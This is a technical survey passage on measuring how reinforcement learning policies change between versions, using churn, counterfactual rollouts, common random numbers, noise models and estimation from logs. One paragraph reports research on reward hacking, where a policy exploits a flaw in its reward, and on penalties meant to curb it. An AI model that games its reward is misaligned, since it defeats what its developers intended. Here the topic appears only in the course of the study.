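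Churn may help agents explore. DoubleDQN agents still learned well in many games without random exploratory moves, apparently because their constantly changing policies tried enough different actions. When these agents instead chose actions with an older copy of the network, which removed most of the churn from their play, performance collapsed in most games. But they needed only a small part of the churn, and kept most of the benefit when they acted with a separate copy of the network refreshed about every 1,000 updates.

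In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) measured churn only on states outside the current training batch, which separates an update's side effects from its intended changes. They found churn in several algorithms, including PPO. PPO limits how far an update can move the probability of an action, but it applies the limit only to states in the batch. Churn can push the policy past that limit in other states, and nothing in the algorithm detects it.

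Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of states and penalises any change in the network's outputs on those states. They measured that change with KL divergence for policies with random actions and with the squared difference between the actions for deterministic ones. The penalty reduced churn and improved returns in most of their tests. On the simulated robot Ant, a PPO agent with a network four times the usual width reached an average return of 4,917 with CHAIN and 3,014 without it. This fits the earlier finding that agents need only a little churn.

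The level of churn also depends on an agent's history. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained agents on sequences of tasks and found that churn grew as the networks lost their ability to learn new ones. Different inputs came to affect the weights in increasingly similar ways, so an update for one state increasingly changed the network's outputs for other states. Adding a penalty like CHAIN's improved performance across 24 such environments. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* proposes to address the same problem by redesigning the network's layers to include a fixed pathway alongside the trained one.

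### Baselines for training noise

The previous section compared two batches of actions from one policy, to allow for chance in sampling. Churn requires another baseline, because if a single update can change the top action in 9% of states, two checkpoints saved moments apart will fail almost any test for identical behaviour. To know how a new data set or reward changed the driving software, an engineer has to find out how much the policy would have changed without it.

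The way to get a baseline with the least compute is to compare checkpoints from late in the old training run with each other, on the same probe set. In R2D2, Schaul and colleagues found that disagreement rose quickly with the number of updates between two checkpoints and then levelled off, generally between 20% and 60% of states. After 100 updates the policy differed from its starting point little more than after 20, which suggests that many of the same states kept switching back and forth. Checkpoints one update apart would therefore give far too low a baseline for R2D2. In some games, such as Gravitar with DoubleDQN, changes kept accumulating, so the checkpoints should be as far apart as the amount of extra training the new version received. They should also come from the same stage of training, since churn tends to be higher early on and can grow again as training continues.

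Checkpoints from one run share most of their history, so comparing them understates how much separate runs differ. If the engineers trained the new version from scratch, the fairer baseline comes from repeating the old training several times with different random seeds. Suppose the repeated runs disagree with each other in 15% of probe states, and the new version disagrees with them in 16%. The new policy does act differently in those states, and passengers will experience the difference whatever its cause, but there is no evidence that the new data produced it.

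A convincing test takes many runs. If the new data had no effect, every run would be equally likely to differ most from the others. With five old runs and one new run, the new run would therefore be the most unusual by chance one time in six. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 old runs. Few developers can afford that many for a large model, but using several new runs instead of one would make the comparison more efficient.

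An overall disagreement rate within the normal range doesn't rule out a serious change. For example, the old runs might differ in lane position but all brake for pedestrians. A new version that differs from them just as often, but by failing to brake for pedestrians, would pass a test based on the average. The analyst can catch this by looking for states in which all the old runs choose the same action and the new version chooses a different one.

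### Weighting by what the change costs

Since many changes are harmless, an analyst may want to weight each one by its effect on the return. Let Q₁(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the old policy afterwards. The cost of the change in state s is

cost(s) = Σₐ [π₁(a|s) − π₂(a|s)] Q₁(s,a)

This is the new policy's average advantage from the performance difference lemma, with the sign reversed. Suppose braking in front of a pedestrian has a value of 8 and not braking has a value of 0. Reducing the braking probability from 0.8 to 0.6 lowers the expected value by 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. In front of an empty cardboard box, where braking has a value of 8 and driving on has a value of 7.9, the same reduction lowers it by only 0.02. Every action divergence is the same for both changes, although the loss in the first case is 80 times as large.

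The weighting is only as accurate as the value estimates it uses. Witty and colleagues' agents overestimated their future reward in unfamiliar states, which are often the states an analyst worries about. Like probe states trained to predict return, the weighted measure also misses changes that don't affect the reward, and gains and losses can cancel in its average. It is best reported beside an unweighted divergence. It also assumes that the old policy resumes after a single action, so it leaves out what happens when the new policy keeps acting.

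### Small differences in action, large differences in state

As in the doorway example from the first section, policies that act almost alike can visit very different states. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) simulate patients with type 1 diabetes and show that a policy whose reward counts the cost of insulin tends to give slightly less of it than a trusted base policy. The two policies' action distributions are close, yet the patients' glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Training with a penalty on action divergence from the base policy failed to improve the patients' health beyond the base policy's level, whereas a penalty on the divergence between occupancy measures improved the health score from about −72,600 to −47,600. (For a chatbot's single reply, treated as one action, the two penalties are the same.) But an occupancy penalty measures only how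 far an agent has moved from the base policy, and a better policy may also need to visit new states. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) raise this objection in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. In four gridworlds, they looked for a penalty weight that would rank a policy trained on the intended reward above both a safe reference policy and one that exploited a flaw in the reward. No such weight existed in any of ten runs in one gridworld, and one existed in at most 60% of runs in two others. In the fourth, the share was 40% to 100%, depending on the divergence and on how they derived the policies. This shows a weakness of the penalty in small environments but doesn't overturn the glucose result, because they scored finished policies without training any under the penalty, and they were proposing a rival method.

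## Running two policies onward from the same state

A probe set shows where two policies act differently, but not whether the difference matters. A car that passes a parked lorry on the left instead of the right may be in the same place ten seconds later, whereas a single turn at a fork can change the rest of the trip. Instead of estimating the cost of such differences, as in the previous section, a counterfactual rollout tests their consequences directly. The analyst restarts the agent from a saved state under each policy and compares what happens:

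1. Run one policy and stop at a state of interest, such as a disagreement state.
2. Save the simulator's complete state, the memory of every agent in it, and the state of the random-number generator.
3. Run the old policy for k steps and record the result.
4. Restore everything saved in step 2 and run the new policy for k steps.
5. Compare the two branches, for example by position, reward or collisions.
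6. Repeat with fresh random numbers and from other saved states, and average the differences.

It is easy to leave out part of the state when saving it. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes FLARE, a simulator in which eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a spreading fire. The program saves positions, water supplies and refill timers as well as the fire, because a crew's position, for example, can block an aircraft's drop. To check for missing state, the analyst can run the old policy twice from the same save. If the two runs differ, something is missing. If the new policy has its own memory, the analyst should build that memory by feeding the network the inputs that led up to the saved state, for the reasons given in the section on probe sets.

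The analyst also has to decide how much of the old policy's behavior to change. In the earlier trip with a fork, the old policy takes the main road and earns 5. If the analyst changes only the choice at the fork and hands control back to the old policy, the expected return falls to 4. If the new policy stays in control and also handles the obstacle, the return rises to 8. The first rollout measures the advantage of one action, and the second measures the closed-loop policy effect from that state onward. Starting both policies at the beginning of a run would give one column of the policy-by-environment crossing.

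The number of steps k matters too. With a small k, the comparison misses delayed effects. In FLARE, a strip cleared of fuel may stop the fire long after a crew cuts it, and a one-step rollout misses that benefit. More chance events separate the branches when k is large. The episode can also end before the choice of action makes a difference. Moghaddasi replayed all 20 possible actions of single agents to the end of the episode, with 16 sets of random numbers. At eight saved moments, seven of them late in the episode, the choice of action made no difference in 19 to 47 of 64 cases, depending on the trained policy. At eight earlier moments, it made no difference in only 3 to 8.

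### The DISAGREEMENTS method

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) uses rollouts to show people how two agents differ. Its algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, assumes that each agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

1. One policy, the Leader, plays the game. At every state the algorithm also queries the other policy, the Disagreer, without carrying out its action.
2. When the two actions differ, the Disagreer takes over for a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm records the states it reaches.
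3. The simulator returns to the disagreement state and the Leader plays on from there. Its next few states form the other half of the pair.
4. After ten runs the policies swap roles, and the algorithm repeats the whole procedure.
5. The algorithm ranks the pairs by importance and turns the top five for each Leader into short video clips that show both agents at once.

The swap matters because the Leader determines which states the run reaches, so always having the same policy lead would leave the same gap as taking probe states from only that policy's visits. In the trip with a fork, when the old policy leads, the algorithm finds a disagreement at the fork and sends the new policy down the short cut for a few steps, but it doesn't query the old policy during those steps. It detects the difference in how the two policies brake only when the new policy leads.

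To rank the pairs, the algorithm first rescales each agent's value estimates to run from 0 to 1. The value V(s) of a state is the sum of the two agents' estimates, and the importance of a disagreement is the difference between the last states of the two branches:

importance = |V(last state of Leader) − V(last state of Disagreer)|

Amitai and Amir use the last states because two agents can disagree strongly about an action and still end up in the same place. For example, each agent may rate the other's way of overtaking a car as poor, yet both may reach the same position ahead of it.

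They tested the clips using Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. They trained three agents, with average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000, and asked 74 people to pick the better player from each pair. One group watched DISAGREEMENTS clips. The other watched clips from HIGHLIGHTS, an older method that summarises each agent separately by showing the states where its best action has the largest estimated lead over the second best. The DISAGREEMENTS group was correct significantly more often for all three pairs. Some people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one of its clips showed the frog leaping between logs.

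In a second study, 45 participants had to say which of two cars on a simulated highway showed more of a given trait. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one pair of cars, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. For the other pair, DISAGREEMENTS did worse on one question, though not significantly. Participants had no clear preference between the methods.

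The Frogger result is good evidence that the clips help people choose between agents, but not that the benefit comes from selecting states where the agents disagree. HIGHLIGHTS clips show one agent at a time, so showing the two agents side by side may explain part of the gain.

### Differences of skill and differences of preference

The importance score can be low even when two agents disagree strongly, if they have different goals. Suppose a cautious car merges behind another vehicle and a fast car merges in front of it. The cautious car's value estimates are 0.9 for ending up behind and 0.4 for ending up in front, and the fast car's are the reverse. Both last states then have a total value of 1.3, so the importance is zero. The score is high only if both agents rate the last state of one branch well and the last state of the other badly.

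Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, designed a method to pick out this kind of difference. They run both policies for k steps from each disagreement state and attribute the disagreement to preference if it meets three conditions:

- both policies strongly favour their own actions (an average confidence above a threshold of at least 0.8);
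- they give the disagreement state similar values, within about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1;
- after k steps, each gives its own end state about the same value as the other gives its own.

Each merging car's policy gives its own end state a value of 0.9, so the two would pass the check if they were also equally confident and gave the starting position the same value. If one policy gave its own end state a much lower value than the other did, Gajcin and colleagues would attribute the difference to ability.

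However, this comparison scores each policy's results with that policy's own value estimates. A poorly trained policy that overrates its prospects, as Witty and colleagues' Amidar agents did in unfamiliar states, could end in a bad position, assign it a high value, and be mistaken for one with unusual preferences. It is safer to compare the branches on outcomes that don't depend on either agent's estimates, such as travel time and collisions.

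### Common random numbers

A single pair of rollouts can mislead, because a pedestrian may step into the road in one branch and not in the other. Averaging over many pairs removes this noise, but slowly. The analyst can speed it up by giving both branches the same random numbers, a technique called common random numbers. If G₁ and G₂ are the outcomes of the two branches, the variance of their difference is

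Var(G₁ − G₂) = Var(G₁) + Var(G₂) − 2 Cov(G₁, G₂)

The covariance is zero when the random numbers are independent. Sharing them tends to give both cars the same delays, so their outcomes rise and fall together and much of the noise cancels.

Suppose travel times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes under either policy, and the new policy is one minute faster on average. With independent random numbers, the variance of the difference is 100 + 100 = 200, so it takes 3,200 pairs of runs to reduce the standard error to a quarter of a minute. If sharing random numbers gives a correlation of 0.99, the variance is 200 − 198 = 2, and 32 pairs are enough. Sharing doesn't change the average difference. It would increase the variance only if random draws that helped one policy tended to hurt the other.

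Moghaddasi measured how much shared random draws reduce variance in FLARE. At 32 saved moments, the program replayed one step with and without each agent's suppression of the fire and recorded how much burning the suppression prevented. Each comparison used 256 pairs of random draws. The variance was 934 times as large with independent draws as with shared draws, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.999. Suppression can't increase burning in this simulator, so the true effect is never negative, but 46.9% of the measurements with independent draws were below zero, compared with none with shared draws.

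Part of the factor of 934 comes from cases in which the agent's suppression changed nothing, where shared draws give exactly zero every time. Without those cases the factor is still 677. The measurements are also useful in training. Agents rewarded for the burning they each prevented in one step finished with an average burn score of 20.9%, compared with 26.6% for agents that shared a team reward, and they did better in all eight pairs of training runs. (The score measures how long the cells of the map burn.)

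### Shared draws in a driving simulator

Sharing random numbers is harder when the policies are random. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a driving simulator where one neural network controls every vehicle. The network takes a driving style as an input, so with frozen weights it can act like several policies, from cautious to aggressive. When a vehicle fails to reach its goal, the program returns to an earlier state, restores every vehicle's memory, and replays the scene once in the original style and once in each of five others.

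At every time step t, the program draws a number uₜ between 0 and 1 for each vehicle and uses it in all the branches. The vehicle's action is

aₜ = F⁻¹(uₜ; π)

where F⁻¹ lays the action probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and returns the action whose interval contains uₜ. For a choice between braking and not braking, this is the shared-number rule from the previous section's account of total variation, so two branches with similar probabilities usually take the same action. The other vehicles react to what happens in their own branch, so the comparison includes the effect on traffic.

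Every branch runs until the original deadline, even if the vehicle reaches its goal sooner, so that all branches cover the same period for the other vehicles. A retry counts as a success only if the vehicle completes its task without colliding or leaving the road, and no other vehicle has an accident that did not happen, or happened later, under the original style.

Even when five styles are tested with the same random draws, the best result may be due to those particular draws. Wei and colleagues therefore replay the winner and the original style with fresh draws, again shared between the two. Of the failures they searched, 41% had an acceptable retry, and 88% of the selected retries succeeded again. When they trained the network on successful retries without this check, its benchmark score hardly changed (66.2 instead of 66.6 out of 100), but its rate of at-fault collisions was 3.1% instead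 of 2.57%.

Wei and colleagues also found that the starting state mattered. Their method retries from the latest saved state at which the network's estimated return was still fairly high. Networks trained on retries from fixed points 10, 30 and 50 decisions before the failure scored 62.8, 65.2 and 64.6, all below the full method's 66.6. They suggest that starting too late leaves little room to change the outcome, while starting too early brings in decisions unrelated to the failure.

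When the retries used new random numbers but kept the original style, the trained network scored 59.8, barely above the 58.7 it reached with ordinary further training. Most of the gain evidently came from changing the style.

### When the branches drift apart

Common random numbers work only while each number is used for the same thing in both branches. Suppose a simulator takes its numbers from a single list, and the new policy reaches a crossing with one extra pedestrian. The simulator uses a number for that pedestrian, so every later number in that branch is used for something different. The number that made a van turn left under the old policy may set the timing of a traffic light under the new one.

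Using separate random numbers for each vehicle and time step, as in Wei and colleagues' simulator, prevents this mix-up, but the two branches can still reach different situations. Once the two cars are on different roads, the number 0.7 might make one driver change lanes and another brake. The covariance between the branches' outcomes then shrinks towards zero, and the variance of the difference approaches its value for independent draws. The average difference is still correct, because each branch still follows the right probabilities, but measuring it takes many more rollouts.

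FLARE shows that long rollouts can give imprecise results even with shared draws. The factor of 934 applies to a single step. When Moghaddasi replayed single actions to the end of the episode, the measured differences between actions were about as large as their sampling error after 16 replays per action. Two halves of eight replays gave almost unrelated results, scoring between −0.45 and 0.15 for the four policies tested, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement in pattern and 0 means none. For one policy Moghaddasi ran 256 replays per action, which still did not meet the precision standard set in advance for ranking the actions.

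The replays did show that learned value estimates can misjudge the differences between actions. Each of the four policies had a critic, a network trained to predict the team's return. The critics explained 91% to 95% of the variance in returns, but the differences they predicted between actions were about 9 to 16 times too large. At earlier moments, with 64 replays per action, the error was 20 to 42 times the size of the measured differences. This can happen because differences between actions can be much smaller than the errors in predicted returns. It is a reason for caution about any method that ranks disagreements by estimated value, including the cost formula in the previous section and DISAGREEMENTS.

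### What would have happened in this episode

The rollouts described so far estimate what would happen on average from a given state. After a crash, an investigator may instead ask whether that crash would have happened if the old software had been driving. This question is about a single episode, with the same chance events held fixed. The average isn't enough to answer it, because software that crashes in 1% of such situations might have been certain to crash in this one.

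In a simulator, the saved random numbers provide an answer, although it depends on how the programmer chose to turn numbers into events. On a real road there is nothing to restore. The investigator needs a causal model of the noise, which writes the next state as a fixed function of the current state, the action and an unobserved random term u:

s′ = f(s, a, u)

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) sets out the calculation. The analyst finds the values of u that could have produced the observed step, keeps them, changes the action, and recomputes the next state.

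Different functions f can fit the same data and give different answers. In the first section's example, a car behind an obstacle gets clear at the next step with probability 0.1 if it brakes and 0.5 if it steers around. If the car braked and got clear, the functions can disagree about whether it would also have got clear by steering. Here u and v are independent random numbers between 0 and 1.

| Noise model | Gets clear by braking if | Gets clear by steering if | Would steering have worked this time? |
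|---|---|---|---|
| Same luck | u < 0.1 | u < 0.5 | Certainly |
| Separate luck | u < 0.1 | v < 0.5 | With probability 0.5 |
| Opposite luck | u < 0.1 | u ≥ 0.5 | Certainly not |

All three models give the right probabilities for both actions. No record can distinguish between them, because the car never brakes and steers at the same moment. More data would make the estimates of 0.1 and 0.5 more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty in the last column.

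A common choice is the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag proposed for such questions in 2019. If the possible next states have probabilities pᵢ, the model adds an independent random term gᵢ to the logarithm of each one and picks the largest total:

s′ = the state i with the largest log pᵢ + gᵢ

The terms gᵢ come from the Gumbel distribution, which makes each state win with exactly its probability pᵢ. To answer a counterfactual question, the analyst finds the values of gᵢ that fit the observed result, keeps them, and substitutes the probabilities for the other action. The result can change from one state to another only if the new action makes the second state more likely relative to the first. In the example, steering makes getting clear more likely, so the answer under this model is "certainly", as in the first row. The rule is plausible, but it rests on an assumption about how luck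 works that data on actions and results can't confirm.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, assume noise monotonicity instead. This assumption orders the possible results and requires that a larger random number never gives an earlier result. It agrees with the Gumbel-max model when there are only two possible results, but can differ when there are three or more. Where no such assumption is safe, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest calculating bounds, which can be useless or quite tight. For the car that braked and got clear, the probability that steering would also have freed it could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the car had braked and stayed stuck, that probability would lie between 0.44 and 0.56 under any noise model.

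The choice of noise model matters much less for averages. Kim and colleagues note that any noise model consistent with the transition probabilities gives an unbiased estimate of how to improve a policy. They use such models to edit a recorded run instead of simulating a new one. When the environment is harder to predict than the effects of actions, as with weather that the agent can't influence, they prove that a model that edits recorded runs can have a smaller worst-case error than one that must predict everything.

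### Following the effect of one action

Changing a single action can alter an outcome both by changing the environment and by leading agents to act differently later. Triantafyllou and colleagues separate these effects by comparing three runs with the same noise. In their main example, an AI system recommends a treatment in each round for a simulated hospital patient with sepsis, and a clinician accepts or overrides it. The observed treatment failed. The researchers ask what would have happened if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, instead of mechanical ventilation.

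| Run | Treatment at step 10 | Later treatments | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Original | Original | 0 |
| Mixed | Original | Those that would have followed the alternative | 0.374 |
| Alternative | Alternative | Those that would have followed the alternative | 0.82 |

The total effect of the alternative treatment is 0.82. Going from the observed run to the mixed run changes only the later actions, so 0.374 of the effect (45.6%) passes through them. Going from the mixed run to the alternative run changes only the treatment at step 10 and its effects on the patient, so the other 0.446 (54.4%) passes through the patient's state. The two parts sum to the total for the same reason that the visitation and policy effects did earlier.

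Here too, the result can depend on which change is made first. The researchers could have used a different mixed run, with the alternative treatment at step 10 and the original treatments afterwards. The difference between that run and the observed one is also an effect that passes through the state, but it and the 0.374 need not add up to 0.82, because the two changes can interact.

None of the policies changes in these runs. The AI and the clinician choose different treatments later because they see a patient in a different condition. The part that "passes through the agents" is therefore the response of fixed policies to new states.

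Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the 45.6% between the two agents. The AI's later recommendations account for 26.5% of the total effect and the clinician's later choices for 19.1%. They suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's responses might bear 73.5% of the responsibility for the action at step 10 instead of all of it.

In their second environment, two robots deliver coloured objects on a grid, following instructions from a language model planner. Coloured cells carry random penalties, which are much smaller for a robot carrying an object of the same colour. In the observed run, both robots deliver pink objects, and the total return is 183.2. The researchers then force the second robot to pick up a green object. The planner redirects it to the green delivery point, and in one sampled continuation the return is 199.0. The green object earns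 30 less than the pink one, but the robot's penalties fall from 100 to 55 and its shorter trip saves another 0.8.

The two parts of this effect have opposite signs. In the mixed run, the second robot still carries the pink object but makes the moves meant for the green one. It crosses four green cells with the wrong colour, at a penalty of 30 to 50 per cell. The mixed run earns less than the observed one, so the part through later actions is negative and the part through the state is larger than the total. Reporting the parts as percentages of the total, as in the hospital example, would therefore be confusing. The mixed run is also artificial, since no planner would send a robot with a pink object down the green route.

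In another version, the researchers instead change the planner's instruction to tell the second robot to fetch the green object. The robots make the same moves as before, and the expected total effect is the same, but all of it now passes through the agents' actions because the planner can't act on the grid directly. The sampled return was 209.0, 10 higher than in the first version. Since the moves were identical, that difference was due to chance, yet it is nearly two-thirds as large as the 15.8 gained in the first sample. One sampled continuation is clearly not enough, and the researchers used 100 for each estimate.

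They also ran a larger test in the hospital simulator. They selected 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments. Each action had an estimated effect of at least 0.8 on the outcome. When they measured the AI's and the clinician's contributions separately, keeping the other's later actions as observed, the sum missed the joint effect by up to 95%. The Shapley shares avoid this gap. The clinician's share fell as the simulated clinician became more willing to accept the AI's recommendations, and reached zero when the clinician accepted all of them.

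These figures depend on the assumption of noise monotonicity, which the researchers couldn't check in the hospital simulator because they didn't know its true causal model. They repeated the analysis with five other random orderings of the possible results and reached similar conclusions. That makes it less likely that one arbitrary ordering produced the pattern, but all six analyses make the same assumption about noise.

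## Estimating the two parts from logged behaviour

Probe sets and counterfactual rollouts both require a copy of the agent that the analyst can run, but an insurer or a rival may have only records of what the agent did. Suppose such an observer has a log from each of two periods, listing the states the agent met and the action it took in each one. To divide the change in behaviour into a visitation effect and a fixed-state policy effect, as before, the observer has to estimate both from the logs.

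### Testing for an unchanged policy

The hypothesis to test is that the agent's action probabilities are the same in both periods, in every state it meets:

π₁(a|s) = π₂(a|s)

Statisticians call this conditional two-sample testing. In *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) restate the hypothesis as saying that, given the state, the action does not depend on the period. *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022) points out that an ordinary test of whether the two logs look alike is not enough, because the logs also differ when only the states have shifted.

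The test is easy if the same few states recur. The observer shuffles the period labels among all the records for one state many times and checks how often the actions differ as much between the shuffled periods as between the real ones. If they rarely do, the policy has probably changed in that state.

Estimating the two parts is much harder if the state includes continuous quantities such as speed and distance. Lee and colleagues prove that a test that raises false alarms at most 5% of the time for every unchanged policy also detects any real change at most 5% of the time. No exact state occurs twice, so the logs can't rule out a single policy whose braking probability varies sharply between almost identical states. The observer has to make a further assumption, for example that the agent acts similarly in similar states.

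### Matching, regression and reweighting

To estimate the effects, the observer needs to know how often the old policy would have braked in the new states, Σ d₂(s)π₁(a|s). Suppose the logs for the driving agent contain 1,000 steps each:

| | Old log | New log |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 900 steps, braked in 90 | 600 steps, braked in 60 |
| Obstacle ahead | 100 steps, braked in 80 | 400 steps, braked in 240 |
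| Overall braking rate | 17% | 30% |

In **matching**, the observer groups the old records by state, finds the braking rate in each group, and averages these rates, weighting each by its state's share of the new log. This gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. If exact states don't recur, the observer can pair each new record with the most similar old records and average the actions in those old records. Close matches become scarce as the state includes more variables.

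**Regression.** The observer uses the old log to fit a model that predicts the probability of braking from the state, applies it to every state in the new log, and averages the predictions. With only two states, the model learns the rates 0.1 and 0.8, and the average is again 0.38. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a generalisation of the Oaxaca–Blinder method that doesn't require a linear model.

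**Reweighting.** The observer averages the old actions but gives more weight to states that are more common in the new log. The correct weight is d₂(s)/d₁(s), which a classifier can estimate:

1. Combine the two logs and hide the actions.
2. Train the classifier to predict from the state alone which log a record came from. Call the predicted probability of the new log β(s).
3. Give each old record the weight β(s)/(1 − β(s)) × n₁/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of records in the old and new logs.
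4. Average the old actions with these weights.

Of the 500 obstacle records, 400 are new, so β is 0.8 and the weight is 4. On clear road, β is 0.4 and the weight is 2/3. The weighted average is (90 × 2/3 + 80 × 4)/1,000 = 0.38.

All three methods therefore give a visitation effect of +0.21 and a fixed-state policy effect of −0.08. The standard error of the policy effect is about 0.02 if the steps are independent, in which case chance alone is unlikely to explain the effect. But steps from the same drive, like probe states, are rarely independent, so it is safer to calculate the standard error from whole drives. Fitting the model to the new log and applying it to the old states would give the policy-first split.

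The weights can also be used to test whether the policy changed. Lee and colleagues reweight one log so that its states match the other's, then train a second classifier to tell the two logs apart by state and action together. If the policy is unchanged, no classifier can do better than 50% on average. Otherwise the best possible accuracy is ½ plus half the average total variation between the policies. For the driving agent, with the old log reweighted, that is 0.5 + ½ × 0.4 × 0.2 = 54%, so an accuracy barely above chance can indicate a serious change. Errors in the estimated weights can cause false alarms. *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) describes a related test designed to be less sensitive to these errors.

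### Protection against a wrong model

Regression fails if the model of the policy is wrong, and reweighting fails if the weights are wrong. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues combine them. Let b be 1 if the car brakes and 0 if it doesn't, m(s) the model's prediction, and w(s) the estimated weight. The estimate is

[average of m(s) over the new log] + [average of w(s)(b − m(s)) over the old log]

The second average corrects the model using its errors on the old log. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a braking probability of 0.5 before obstacles. Regression alone gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26. In the old log, obstacles make up 10% of records, with a weight of 4 and an average error of 0.3. The correction is therefore 0.1 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which brings the total to the correct value of 0.38. If the model is right, its errors average zero in every state, so wrong weights make no difference.

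If both are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. With a weight of 2 on obstacles instead of 4, the estimate is 0.26 + 0.06 = 0.32. The remaining error of 0.06 is the product of the two mistakes and the share of obstacles (2 × 0.3 × 0.1). Small mistakes in both therefore produce a very small error, which helps when the observer uses flexible methods that learn slowly, such as neural networks.

When a state has several parts, such as weather that affects traffic, the observer may want to know how much each contributed. The method then uses one regression and one set of weights for each part. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues call it multiply robust because only one of the pair has to be right at each stage. In their simulations, they deliberately left the squared terms out of either the regressions or the classifiers, and the combined estimate did as well as whichever method was still correct.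 When they left the squared terms out of both, the estimate's error was significantly larger than with correct models. They recommend fitting the models on one subset of the data and calculating the estimate on another.

### States that appear in only one log

These methods all need overlap, meaning that both logs contain the states being compared. Suppose the old log has 1,000 steps of clear road and no obstacles, and the new log is the same as in the earlier example. The car now brakes before 60% of obstacles, but we can't tell from the old log whether it used to brake before the same share, all of them or none. The old policy's braking rate on the new mix of states could therefore be anything from 0.06 to 0.46, and the policy effect anything from +0.24 to −0.16.

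No method can narrow that range from the logs alone. Matching has no obstacle states in the old logs to compare with the new ones, and the weight for obstacles would be 0.4 divided by zero. Regression can produce an estimate only by extrapolating from clear road. Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, exclude such states from their test, because one could assume any action probabilities there without contradicting the data. The observer can still estimate the policy effect on the old mix of states, which is zero because the car brakes as often on clear road as before, but this estimate doesn't measure the effect on obstacles.

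The two logs can also overlap too little to be useful. If the old log contained only four obstacles, each would have a weight of 100, and a different action at just one of them would move the estimate by 0.1. Lee and colleagues warn that very uneven weights can make their tests unstable. Capping the weights helps, but the estimate then no longer describes the full mix of new states. It is more transparent to compare the policies only where both logs have plenty of records, and to report how much of the new log that covers.

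### State that nobody recorded

Even when the recorded states overlap perfectly, a shift in an unrecorded part of the state can look like a policy change, as the mix of pedestrians and parked cars did earlier. Suppose the car brakes more readily with a passenger on board, but the log doesn't record passengers. The table gives three histories for obstacle states.

| | Share of obstacle states with a passenger | Braking with a passenger | Braking when empty | Braking rate in the log |
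|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the passengers change | 75% → 25% | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.8 → 0.6 |
| Only the policy changes | 75% → 75% | 0.9 → 0.7 | 0.5 → 0.3 | 0.8 → 0.6 |
| Both change | 75% → 25% | 0.9 → 0.95 | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.8 → 0.8 |

The first two histories produce the same log. In both cases, a test on a million records would almost certainly reject the hypothesis that the policy was unchanged, but in the first case the car's policy had not changed. In the third, the policy changed but the test does not detect it.

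Outside knowledge can limit how much of the drop in braking a hidden variable could explain. A shift in a hidden yes-or-no variable can change the braking rate by at most the size of the shift times the variable's effect on braking, here 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If engineers know that a passenger never changes the braking probability by more than 0.1, passengers can't explain the whole drop.

The same difficulty arises in Quintas-Martinez and colleagues' study of the wage gap between men and women in a 2015 United States survey. Women earned $7.91 an hour less on average, and most of the gap came from differences in pay between men and women with the same education and occupation. (Budhathoki and colleagues' census result, which pointed to occupation, used older data and a different measure of income.) The survey doesn't record work experience, so this unexplained part of the gap includes any effect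 of experience, along with any discrimination. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues argue that the omission doesn't bias their estimate of the unexplained part. But someone observing an agent could still be wrong to call such a difference a policy change, because it may include the effects of variables that weren't recorded.

### Detecting a switch by an opponent

An agent that plays against others often has to solve this problem during the game. It can't query its opponent, and if the opponent changes its policy, the agent's best response may change too. To the agent, the opponent is part of the environment, so a new opponent policy changes the transitions the agent experiences.

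DriftER, an algorithm from 2015, looks for a rise in prediction errors. Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions*, tested it in Power TAC, a simulated energy market:

1. The agent explores for 25 time slots and builds a model of how the market, including the opponent, responds to its bids.
2. It calculates the best bids against that model.
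3. At every later step it predicts what will happen and marks the prediction right or wrong.
4. It calculates a confidence interval for its error rate. With a fixed opponent, the upper limit should fall as data accumulate.
5. If the upper limit rises in most of the last few steps, the agent concludes that the opponent has switched, discards the model and starts again.

The opponent first bid at a limit price of 20 and switched to 34 at slot 100 of 250. Over ten runs, DriftER took an average of 33 slots to detect the switch (standard deviation 14). MDP-CL, an earlier method that compares whole models at fixed intervals, took an average of 85 (standard deviation 55). DriftER's model predicted 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 58% for MDP-CL. A model of the same kind also predicted 68% correctly against an opponent that never switched, so most of DriftER's remaining errors probably came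 from the model's simplicity.

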